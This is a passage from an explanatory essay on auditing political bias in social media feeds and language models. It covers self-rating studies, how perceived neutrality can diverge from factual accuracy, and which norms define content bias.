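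The 2023 browser-extension study of Twitter asked participants to rate posts from their own feeds, so every change in the mix of users also changed the mix of raters. In the imaginary feed, users rating their own content would produce scores of −0.10 and 0.00 for the two parties, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.50 if either party rated everything. Auditors who rely on self-ratings may therefore underestimate how far apart two groups' feeds are. Comparing one person's ranked and chronological feeds is safer because the same person rates both.

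### Perceived slant and accuracy

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, raters saw less left-leaning slant, trusted the answers more and considered them better. The change in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. Harrison describes an answer from an Alibaba model that raters saw as left-leaning. It argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives nobody a second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states disagree.

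The death penalty suits this kind of test because people can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about which values matter most. For factual questions, perceived neutrality is a poor guide to quality. Suppose most people in both parties believe that a tax cut paid for itself, but the official accounts show that it did not. Both parties may see the correct answer as left-leaning and an answer that calls the matter uncertain as neutral. A test that rewards answers both parties consider neutral would then score the wrong answer higher.

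Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may consider an incorrect answer neutral, and that a correct answer may not seem neutral to them. The researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and Hall suggested that even the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased. Harrison also objects that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. An answer that gives equal space to keeping and changing a law leaves the law in place, which will not seem neutral to someone who thinks the law is unjust.

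*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) adapts item response theory, a method for scoring exams, to detect ideological bias in language models without relying on subjective human evaluations. Somebody still has to choose the questions and decide which answers count as left-wing. Using models as judges, as the Princeton audit of ChatGPT did, replaces human raters with raters that can also misjudge slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

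An auditor needs a norm to turn a description of a text into a finding of bias, whoever does the rating. *On Measuring Bias in Online Information* (Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2017) proposes several norms, including the material available to the system, opinion polls and lists compiled by experts, and defines content bias as the distance from the chosen norm. Suppose 60% of the arguments in a chatbot's answers favour abolishing the death penalty, while 40% of the public does. The answers are 10 percentage points from an even split and 20 from public opinion. Democrats and Republicans could agree on the count of arguments and still disagree about which norm the chatbot should meet.
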